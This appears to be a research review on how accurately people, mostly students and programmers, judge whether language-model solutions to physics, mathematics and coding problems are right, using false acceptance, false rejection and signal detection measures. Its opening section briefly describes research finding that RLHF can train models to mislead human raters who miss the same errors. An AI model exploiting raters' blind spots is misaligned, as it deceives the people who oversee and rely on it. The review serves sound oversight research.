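# How Well People Detect Incorrect Language-Model Solutions to Technical Problems

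## What is measured when a person checks a model's answer?

Language models' solutions to technical problems in physics, programming, mathematics, medicine and law usually read well, but some are wrong. Research on error detection measures how well people tell the wrong solutions from the right ones. A checker, the person who judges whether a solution is correct, can fail by accepting a wrong solution or rejecting a right one. These two failures have different causes and consequences, and findings differ on which is more common.

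People's judgements of a model's answers affect both whether they use those answers and how models are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model to imitate those ratings, and they then adjust the first model so that its outputs earn high scores from the second. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that developers want correct outputs, but collect ratings from individual people with limited time and optimise against an automatic imitation of those ratings. If raters miss the same kind of error, training can reward the model for exploiting this. Evaluations also depend on human judgement when people grade outputs or write the answer key, and OpenAI's July 2026 post *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that evaluation results inform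 the company's deployment decisions. Judging outputs is harder when a model knows more about the task than its raters do. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives as examples an AI assistant for the rater and a debate between strong models with a human judge.

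### The two errors and their names

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice physics questions. With each question came a solution from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, consisting of a chosen option and a brief rationale. The student marked Yes or No for whether the solution was correct and rated their own confidence on a three-point scale. On the first mechanics question GPT-5.1 had picked option C, and the correct option was B, so a student who marked Yes accepted a wrong solution. On the second, GPT-5.1 had correctly picked D, and a student who marked No rejected a right one. Every verdict falls into one of four cells:

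| | Solution is correct | Solution is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker judges it correct** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Checker judges it incorrect** | false rejection | correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect solutions that checkers judge correct. The false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that checkers judge incorrect. The false acceptance rate differs from the share of accepted solutions that are incorrect, which also depends on how many of the solutions were incorrect to begin with.

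Many papers use other names, and the meaning of "false positive" depends on which verdict a paper counts as positive. Wen and colleagues count "correct" as the positive verdict, so their false positive is a wrong output that a person approved, which is a false acceptance. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts rejection as positive, so a "hit" is an error caught and a "false alarm" is a right answer rejected. A wrong solution that a person accepts is therefore a false positive under the first convention and a miss, or false negative, under the second. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) uses the first convention, treating correct solutions as the positive class, although its subject is finding flaws.

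In some papers, terms such as "false positive" and "miss" describe something other than a verdict on a model's answer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme, so a false positive means accepting a theme that was absent. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* applies "miss" and "false alarm" to the errors of a pill-recognition system, not those of the pharmacist. Deutsch and Oca use the plainer terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection", but one sentence of their results says the students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, while the figures next to it show the reverse. It is safest to go by a rate's denominator rather than its label, because any rate computed over wrong solutions measures either acceptance of errors or its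 complement.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Many studies report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Suppose two checkers, Ruth and Tom, each judge the same 100 solutions, 50 correct and 50 incorrect.

| | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 80% |
| **Tom** | 2 of 50 (4%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 80% |

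Ruth accepts more than a third of the incorrect solutions, while Tom rejects more than a third of the correct ones. An employer who saw only the last column would miss this difference and think the two were interchangeable.

Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of the solutions shown that are correct. If Ruth and Tom check a new batch in which 90 of 100 solutions are correct, and both keep the same error rates, Ruth's expected accuracy rises to about 93% and Tom's falls to about 67%. Someone who marked Yes on every item without reading would score 90%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used tasks in which the model's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant could reach 75% accuracy by pure deference, which means adopting the model's answer because the model gave it, without establishing that it is right.

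### Sensitivity and threshold

Accuracy mixes together how well a checker can tell wrong solutions from right ones and how readily they reject solutions. Signal detection theory separates the two. Psychologists developed it for people who must decide whether a faint signal is present in noise, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for people who watch over AI. When a person checks a solution, the signal is an error. Each solution raises some doubt in the checker's mind, and the checker rejects it if that doubt exceeds a cut-off. Wrong solutions raise more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap because some wrong solutions look fine and some right ones look odd.

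Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between right and wrong solutions in how much doubt they raise in the checker. The threshold, written c, is how much doubt the checker needs before rejecting a solution. Both are calculated from two observed rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong solutions the checker rejects, or one minus the false acceptance rate. The false alarm rate is the share of right solutions the checker rejects, also called the false rejection rate.

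d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas for d' and c assume that doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong solutions. Doubt is measured in standard deviations, with the average right solution at 0 and the average wrong one at d'. If the checker rejects every solution whose doubt exceeds a cut-off k, then z(false alarm rate) = −k and z(hit rate) = d' − k. Subtracting the first from the second gives d'. Minus half their sum gives c, which equals k − d'/2, the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the curves. c is positive for a checker who needs a lot of doubt before rejecting a solution and negative for one who rejects readily. When d' is zero, the detector cannot tell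 signal from noise (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019).

Ruth rejects 64% of the wrong solutions and 4% of the right ones. Since z(64%) is 0.36 and z(4%) is −1.75, her d' is 2.11 and her c is +0.70. Tom rejects 96% of the wrong solutions and 36% of the right ones, which gives the same d' of 2.11 but a c of −0.70. They distinguish wrong solutions from right ones equally well, but Tom is more inclined to reject a solution.

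Suppose a colleague then warns Ruth that the model makes a lot of mistakes. On the next 100 solutions, again half of them correct, she catches 43 of the 50 errors instead of 32, and rejects 9 correct solutions instead of 2. Her accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. In a study that reported only accuracy, or only errors caught, the warning would seem to have made her better at finding errors. But her d' fell slightly, from 2.11 to 2.00, while c shifted from +0.70 to −0.08. Any claim that training or an AI assistant helps people spot errors therefore needs both the share of errors caught and the share of correct solutions rejected.

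Real data can show the same pattern. Benk and Miller gave their 290 participants different kinds of AI support, or none, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. But participants who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those who worked alone. Chen and colleagues tested five language models as checkers, not people, but their experiment shows how much the rejection of correct answers can change while error detection stays high. The models caught over 99% of planted errors whether or not the answer came with an explanation of how it was reached. As that explanation grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct answers to rejecting 96%.

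A hit rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite, and such rates are common when a checker sees only a handful of errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends the usual correction, which adds one half to each count and one to each total, and advises estimating sensitivity across several items. With very few items, the correction largely determines the result. A student who judged all four of Deutsch and Oca's solutions correctly would get a corrected hit rate of 2.5/3 and a corrected false alarm rate of 0.5/3. The resulting d' of 1.93 is lower than Ruth's, although the student made no mistakes. For small studies, the two raw error rates, pooled over checkers, are more informative. The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does.

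### Where reference verdicts come from

To score a checker, researchers need a reference verdict, a trusted judgement of whether the solution is correct. For exam-style questions, this verdict comes from an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts re-examine the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for language models that covers many subjects. They confirmed 668 items, corrected the question, worked solution or final answer in 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. One flawed item concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up text generation in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers.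 The correct answer is exactly 1, but a checker who approved it would have been recorded as making a false acceptance.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two more faults, which are ambiguous questions whose answer key allows only one reading and automatic scoring that marks a right answer wrong because of its format. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that errors in older question sets reappear in newer ones whose makers assumed the original labels were correct.

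The usual reference for programs is a test suite, which runs the code and checks what it does. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks from real software projects, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task description omits, so they fail working code. Others cover too little and pass incomplete fixes. A checker who rightly approves working code that fails its tests appears to have made a false acceptance, and one who rightly rejects an incomplete fix that passes appears to have made a false rejection. An earlier audit, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, found that at least 59.4% of the problems it examined had tests that reject functionally correct code. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, which are more likely to have such tests, so the figure does not apply to the whole set.

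When neither an answer key nor a test can establish whether an answer is correct, researchers rely on experts or on careful readers with unlimited time. Wen and colleagues used reading questions whose correct answers came from three to five people working without a time limit. Even experts cannot settle every case. The *FindTheFlaws* datasets pair solutions with expert notes on their errors, and in one of them annotators marked only 222 of 319 medical items as reliable.

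Mathematics has the strictest reference, a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof by computer. This check shows whether the formal statement follows, but not whether it means the same thing as the original problem, as *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) stresses. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists translation errors that can still leave a provable statement, including omitting an assumption, reversing an implication and weakening the conclusion. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) has a defect category that includes Lean statements asserting an answer that contradicts the original solution. The software can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated one, since patched, that let a bogus short proof of the theorem pass as checked.

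When an answer key contains errors, even a perfect checker can have a measured error rate above zero. If a key marks 50 solutions as incorrect but 5 of them are right, a perfect checker accepts those 5 and gets a false acceptance rate of 10%. This problem grows as models improve, because a strong model that disagrees with the key is more often right. After Zhai and colleagues corrected the question or answer in a set of items, the measured accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on those items rose from 14% to 52%, though some of that gain may come from clearer questions rather than better keys.

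### Design choices that change the result

Error rates from two studies can be unsuitable for direct comparison even when both studies have sound reference verdicts. One reason is that the base rate, the share of solutions that are correct, can differ. Deutsch and Oca set it at half in their survey, although over repeated trials GPT-5.1 gave the right answer 76% of the time on the mechanics questions and 57% of the time on those about electricity and magnetism. Recchia and colleagues set it at 75%. It may be far higher in everyday use, and UK AISI warns that auditors who see a stream of nearly faultless work will find it hard to stay attentive.

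The choice of questions matters at least as much, and it alone may account for a gap between two studies' false acceptance rates. The students in Deutsch and Oca's survey judged questions on basic concepts from courses they had taken or were taking. Recchia and colleagues instead chose questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF and computed false acceptance only over questions that both versions got wrong.

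Time and pay differ widely between studies. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and ten minutes for a program, which checkers could run on their own test cases. Participants in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues spent about seven minutes on a question, and those in the second spent about twenty minutes on online research. For programs, Wen's team paid $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, a scale designed to discourage checkers from staying undecided. Recchia's team told half the participants in their first experiment about a possible £6 bonus and saw no significant effect on accuracy. But the bonus depended on how well an AI performed when it imitated the participant's way of questioning the model, so the result has little bearing on the effect of paying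 for correct verdicts.

Researchers also tell checkers different things about the model. Recchia and colleagues described theirs as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which gives checkers a reason to lean towards Yes before they read the solution. Such messages can affect people's judgments. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made participants less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

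Finally, participants in some studies judge a solution, while in others they answer the question themselves. The engineering students marked a given solution Yes or No. Recchia's participants assigned probabilities to two possible answers before and after seeing the model's answer, and the researchers used the final probabilities to determine whether each participant had sided with the model. In that format, a person who already knows the answer gets credit for resisting a wrong solution without having found an error in it. Studies also score undecided people differently. Wen and colleagues asked checkers how confident they were that an output was correct and counted only confidence above 50% as acceptance, so exactly 50% counted as rejection. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues scored an even split as half right. For the same undecided people, Wen's rule yields a lower false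 acceptance rate and a higher false rejection rate.

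## How well do students and other non-experts tell right solutions from wrong ones?

When ChatGPT was new, research on physics students focused on whether they accepted wrong answers. *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (Suárez and González, 2026) traces two concerns to studies from 2023. Krupp and colleagues warned that students may accept incorrect ChatGPT answers as correct. Dahlkemper and colleagues warned that fluent writing may make scientifically weak answers seem more accurate, especially to students who know little about the topic. Later studies that measured both how often students accept wrong solutions and how often they reject right ones had less uniform results, and in one of them students rejected right solutions more often than they accepted wrong ones.

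### Engineering students who rejected too much

In that study, a survey by Deutsch and Oca of Duke University, 38 engineering students at one university each judged two wrong and two right solutions by GPT-5.1. The students volunteered in response to flyers and emails, and were told in the survey not to use AI tools.

| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who judged it correct | Students who judged it incorrect | Share who were mistaken |
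|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | wrong | 2 | 36 | 5.3% |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | wrong | 4 | 34 | 10.5% |
| Mechanics 2 | right | 34 | 4 | 10.5% |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | right | 26 | 12 | 31.6% |

Students accepted 6 of the 76 wrong solutions they saw, a false acceptance rate of 7.9%, and rejected 16 of the 76 right ones, a false rejection rate of 21.1%. The paper's discussion section gives the direction of these errors correctly, but a sentence in its results section reverses it. The hit rate, the share of wrong solutions that students rejected, is 92.1%. The z-scores of the hit rate and the false rejection rate are 1.41 and −0.80, which give a d' of about 2.2 and a c of about −0.3. As a group, the students told right solutions from wrong ones well and leaned somewhat towards rejection.

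The leaning comes largely from the second question on electricity and magnetism, which accounts for 12 of the 16 false rejections. Without that question, the false rejection rate would be 10.5% and c would be about −0.1, close to neutral. The false rejection rates for the two right solutions differ by 21 percentage points, more than the 13-point gap between the two overall error rates. A larger sample of students would make the four percentages more precise, but it would not show whether students would reject another pair of right solutions as often.

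The survey may also have made students more suspicious, because it asked how confident they were at detecting AI hallucinations before they saw any solutions. The problems came from two standard tests of basic physics concepts, so many students could work out the answer and compare it with GPT-5.1's choice. Engineering students caught most errors under these conditions, but the survey cannot establish how often they would do so on longer problems, or in ordinary coursework where nobody has raised the possibility of an error.

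Students' confidence was a poor guide to whether their verdicts were correct. Most students reported high confidence on all four questions. Several of the six false acceptances came with high confidence, and confidence in the false rejections ranged from low to high.

Students who used AI tools more often judged fewer solutions correctly (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.025). Students who felt more able to detect hallucinations also did worse, but the evidence was weaker (−0.30, p = 0.066). Deutsch and Oca describe both results as lower accuracy in detecting hallucinations, but the score counts verdicts on all four solutions, and students made 16 of their 22 mistakes by rejecting right ones. Frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting, but the correlation can't show which.

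### Reluctance to accept correct solutions

A yes/no question doesn't measure how firmly a student holds a verdict. Suárez and González gave 20 trainee physics teachers in Montevideo more than two options for judging an AI solution. The trainees first wrote down what they would examine in a classmate's solution, then tried to derive the electric field of a charged rod. Each then asked ChatGPT or Gemini to solve the same problem and read the response once. All 20 AI solutions were correct, but no trainee accepted one outright. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it after one or two checks, and four did not accept it.

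If those four count as rejections, the false rejection rate is 20%, almost the same as in Deutsch and Oca's survey. But the researchers point out that declining to accept a solution did not necessarily mean judging it wrong, because some trainees could not check it. Twelve of the 20 had failed to reach a consistent result themselves, and they had trouble following the integrals in the AI's solution. Those who had solved at least part of the problem could check the AI solution's signs, units and method.

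Students who attempt a problem first may still check an AI solution poorly. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026), 15 groups of students solved a problem about a rolling sphere, then assessed a solution by OpenAI's o4-mini to a harder problem of the same kind, which asked for a graph of the sphere's height over time. The model had skipped the numerical calculation needed to draw the graph and gave only a rough description. Many groups still gave it high marks, apparently because it looked polished and organised. Several others were sceptical, but often because of their own misconceptions about the physics. Nine other groups had first critiqued an AI solution with the help of guiding questions, and more of their objections matched those of experts. The study did not count how often these patterns occurred, so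 it provides no error rates.

General distrust of AI does not obviously explain students' caution. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) surveyed 52 physics students before they had a lesson on language models. Of these students, 79% agreed that the models can solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy, and 54% thought the models could accurately check a student's work for mistakes.

### Problems that checkers struggle to solve

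In two other studies, half the solutions were wrong, as in Deutsch and Oca's, but participants accepted far more of the wrong ones. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. The students accepted 52.1% of the wrong solutions and rejected 28.5% of the right ones. Acceptance rates for the four wrong solutions ranged from 47% to 58%. Rejection rates for the right ones varied more, at about 14% for two puzzles and over 40% for the other two.

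The puzzles were meant for pupils four or five years younger, and there was no time limit. But the researchers had deliberately picked wrong solutions that looked trustworthy at first. They also asked "Do you use ChatGPT's recommendation?" rather than whether it was correct, so a student who wanted to try the puzzle alone could answer No without finding an error.

Students who answered No then chose an answer themselves. In the 69 cases where they rejected a wrong solution, they chose the right answer only 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Many of these rejections probably came from vague doubt rather than an identified error, although they count as successes in a table of error rates. Deutsch and Oca did not ask students for the correct option, so their high detection rate may also include some rejections based on vague doubt.

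In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose problems whose answers participants could not verify. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Participants earned $0.25 for every correct verdict. One group of 25 saw only the answers. The reported accuracy and recall imply that this group accepted about 53% of the wrong answers and rejected about 39% of the right ones.

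| Study | Checkers | Problems | False acceptance | False rejection | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | basic physics concepts | 7.9% | 21.1% | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| Puppart and Aru | 36 school students | mathematics puzzles | 52.1% | 28.5% | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Palod and colleagues, answer only | 25 high-school graduates | engineering entrance exam | 53% | 39% | 0.2 | +0.2 |

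The three groups differ in whether they lean toward accepting or rejecting solutions, but they differ much more in sensitivity (d'). Someone who tossed a coin for every verdict would have a d' of zero and accept half of the wrong solutions. The high-school graduates came close to that, with 54% of their verdicts right. Their false acceptance rate of 53% reflects their inability to judge the answers more than any special trust in AI.

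The other four groups in the same experiment saw some reasoning as well as the answer. The group that read R1's full reasoning rejected 24% of the right answers, compared with 39% in the answer-only group, and accepted about the same share of the wrong ones, 55%. A group that read arguments for and against each answer accepted 47% of the wrong ones and rejected 32% of the right ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right from wrong. Their pooled figures do not support this, because the full-reasoning and two-sided groups both had an accuracy of 60.4% and a d' between 0.5 and 0.6. The two groups differed mainly in how many answers they accepted, with readers of the full reasoning accepting more of both the right and the wrong ones.

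Puppart and Aru's experiment also tested whether a short lesson helps. Nineteen of the 36 students spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Students given the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, against 56% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. But they also rejected 37% of the right solutions, against 19%, a statistically significant difference. The d' calculated from these averages is 0.4 with the lesson and 0.7 without it. The groups are too small to show that the lesson did harm, but nothing in these results suggests that it helped students tell right solutions from wrong ones. It mainly made them more inclined to say No, much as the warning did for Ruth in the earlier example.

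*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), an experiment on the length of AI responses, also found that participants accepted wrong responses more often than they rejected right ones. At every length, they were markedly more likely to judge a response correctly when it was right. They were most accurate on right responses of medium length, judging 81% of them correctly.

### Solutions that checkers know to be flawed

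Some researchers tell people that a solution contains errors and ask them to find the errors. This removes most of the temptation to defer to the model, so the errors people miss reflect the difficulty of the task. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, gave students such a task in an exam for a power engineering course at Georgia Tech, taken mostly by final-year undergraduates and first-year graduate students. The problem was to choose an inductor and a switched capacitor that keep a circuit's power factor (the ratio of useful power to total power drawn) as close to one as possible while the load varies. The solution, written by OpenAI's o1 model, contained three errors. Of 30 students, 11 found all three, 5 found two, 7 found one and 7 found none.

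The most important error was o1's plausible choice to cancel the unwanted reactive power exactly at the two ends of the load's range. Moving the cancellation points inwards halves the worst mismatch. One student solved the problem before looking at o1's answer, got the same wrong result and did not know how to continue. Solving a problem independently is a useful check only if the student does not make the same mistake as the model.

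About a year and a half earlier, students on the same course had done much better with a similar problem. GPT-4 had made nearly a dozen errors, including a value off by a factor of about a thousand, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. The comparison is rough because the classes and problems differed, but it suggests that errors became harder to find as models improved. By the end of the second course, OpenAI's newer o3 model could solve both problems with essentially no errors.

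People miss errors in much easier material too. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 participants to judge ten solutions each to school mathematics problems and to identify the faulty step in any they thought wrong. Participants who read the solutions as plain text were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for those who saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram. Of the 500 solutions in the researchers' pool, 450 contained planted errors, so these scores probably reflect the ability to find errors more than the willingness to accept correct work.

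Many people who use AI to analyse business data cannot read the code it writes. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. The participants reviewed eight analyses of a fictional television company's sales that a Llama model had carried out and explained in ordinary language. Every analysis had at least one flaw. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words. They each earned $8, and the three best reviewers received a $6 bonus.

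Virk and Liu report how many participants noticed particular flaws, but not the overall share missed. Participants caught no flaw consistently, only one person noticed many of them, and some flaws that could have led to a bad decision went unnoticed. In one task, the AI had to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Most overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, though a marketer might have been expected to spot this. Omissions like this were harder to catch than explicit mistakes. Lack of technical knowledge explains only part of the result, since about 72% of the flaws participants identified involved data science.

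A second survey, with 18 new participants, presented every analysis as separate steps and, for half of the analyses, also listed two alternatives for each step, such as a different statistical model. Eight of nine people who saw only the steps noticed the single-price flaw, compared with four of nine who also saw alternatives. In groups this small, chance could explain the improvement from five in ten to eight in nine. People who saw alternatives found more flaws in four of the tasks and fewer in three. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives were often too technical to evaluate but may have prompted closer thought.

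All eight analyses were flawed, so the study could not measure how often participants reject sound ones. A reviewer who found fault with everything would do well in this kind of study but be no use as a checker. Some of the participants' objections were mistaken. One participant, for example, wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for training it, which reverses the usual practice.

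### Errors that learners meet while studying

Outside error-detection experiments, people usually consult a model to learn something or finish a task, and checking its answers is secondary. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied this situation using an introductory statistics course with factual errors planted in the chatbot's responses. The 177 participants had an online textbook and could search the web. They could report problems using a button under each response and earn a small bonus for doing so. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

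A learner who didn't press the button may still have noticed the error and moved on, but the practice scores suggest that many participants accepted the errors. They answered 25–30% of the affected problems correctly, compared with 60–66% for learners whose chatbot made no errors.

A follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that shorter responses helped learners detect logical errors. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every response, but the effects on learning were mixed. Constant uncertainty doesn't help learners tell which answers are wrong, so it may also discourage them from using the right ones.

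*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (Maus, Kieser and colleagues, 2025) examined feedback on students' own work. School students in the German Physics Olympiad submitted solutions to a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, revised them after receiving feedback, and then received a second round. They could then rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the feedback appeared factually correct. Two raters found errors in the feedback in 13 of the 64 cases. Only two students mentioned an error in their written comments, though the comments were optional and nobody had asked the students to look for errors.

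On the most frequently attempted problem, students rated the feedback 4.3 on average in the 27 cases where it was correct and 4.0 in the 9 cases where it was not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), but with so few cases the study could easily have missed a real one. A rough calculation from the reported spread gives the difference a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so students may rate correct and incorrect feedback the same, or they may rate incorrect feedback as much as a full point lower.

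Learners in a larger mathematics experiment did think feedback was less accurate when it contained more errors. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to feedback with errors in none, half or all of the instances, or to no feedback. Those who had scored well on a test beforehand were better at recognising faulty feedback as inaccurate.

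## How well do programmers catch errors in AI-written code?

In three studies, programmers missed between 39% and 55% of the errors in AI-written work, even though they could run the code in two of the studies. Being able to run code ought to make its errors easier to catch than those in a physics solution, which a student has to rework to check.

### What a passed test establishes

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try, so tests can miss faults that affect only the untested ones. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted such a fault in a function that merges overlapping class bookings for the same room. The function should join two classes only if the second starts before the first ends. The faulty version used "less than or equal to" instead of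 "less than", so it also joined a class ending at 10:00 to one starting at 10:00. Only tests with back-to-back classes expose the fault, because the function correctly handles classes that overlap or have a gap between them.

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a program is correct when faulty programs rarely pass the same test. Suppose half of a batch of programs are correct, and correct programs always pass. If faulty programs pass 10% of the time, 91% of the programs that pass are correct. If faulty programs pass 90% of the time, only 53% of those that pass are correct, barely more than the 50% in the original batch. A checker can therefore learn more from one test that would catch the likely faults than from ten that would miss them.

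Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves must first understand it, or the change will probably fail. When an AI agent makes the change and it passes the automated tests, the reviewer doesn't have to find out whether they understand it.

Tests can also fail working code, as OpenAI's audits found, for example when programmers wrote them to confirm one particular fix.

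### An early study of ChatGPT's answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They chose similar numbers of popular, average and unpopular questions, and of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions. They found errors in 52% of the answers. Among the errors in code, 48% were faulty logic and 39% were misused or invented library functions. Only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer reports as soon as someone tries to run the program.

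Twelve people, eleven of them students, then judged answers to eight questions drawn at random from the 517. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight wrongly. For each question, participants rated ChatGPT's answer and a human one, without being told which was which. They could run code and search the web, except for Stack Overflow, and all of them tested code from at least one answer. They overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time.

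That figure can't serve as an error rate for people who check current models, because it rests on a handful of answers from a model that is now several generations old. Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, or about four minutes for each pair of answers. An answer also counted as wrong if it contained even one factual, conceptual, coding or terminological error, so a participant who tested the code, found that it worked and overlooked a misused term would have missed an error. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find, as they were in the power engineering exams that Talkington and Molzahn set.

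### Hidden defects in a coding agent's work

Dissanayake's team studied a newer way of working, in which an AI agent edits the program directly and a person decides when it is finished. Their 36 participants, most of whom rated themselves intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, its code contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the supplied tests covered only basic functionality.

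One participant did not work on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 cases. The researchers traced how far each one got:

| Stage reached | All cases (71) | Round 1 (36) | Round 2 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
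| Fixed the defect | 26 | 9 | 17 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through these stages, which brings the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Of the 43 failures, 29 came before anyone had examined a relevant risk. In 6 of those 29, participants relied on the supplied tests alone. In the other 23, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. The remaining 14 failures came at later stages. Five participants examined a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect, five produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant, and four recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

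A billing task shows how specific a useful check has to be. The function was meant to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge passes. A test with a charge and an equal refund exposes the defect, because the code returns the full charge instead of zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect, but only one of 12 fixed the one in the room bookings. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers planted.

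In 39 of the 71 cases (55%), participants neither recognised the defect nor fixed it. This is the closest equivalent to a false acceptance rate, although nobody asked them for a separate verdict on the agent's code.

Participants were usually confident in their code even when they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the finished code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were a better indicator of success. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, on the task where they succeeded.

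Skill in Python also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had fared. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to check beyond the supplied tests in the second round, but more of their checks addressed a relevant risk. They also recognised the defect more often when they had evidence of it, in 19 of 20 cases compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

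Every participant received this feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice. Some of the gain may also have come from suspicion of the experiment itself. One participant said the results had made them expect a trap. More suspicion could lead participants to reject the agent's correct code, but Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Better-aimed tests don't cause such false rejections, because correct code passes them.

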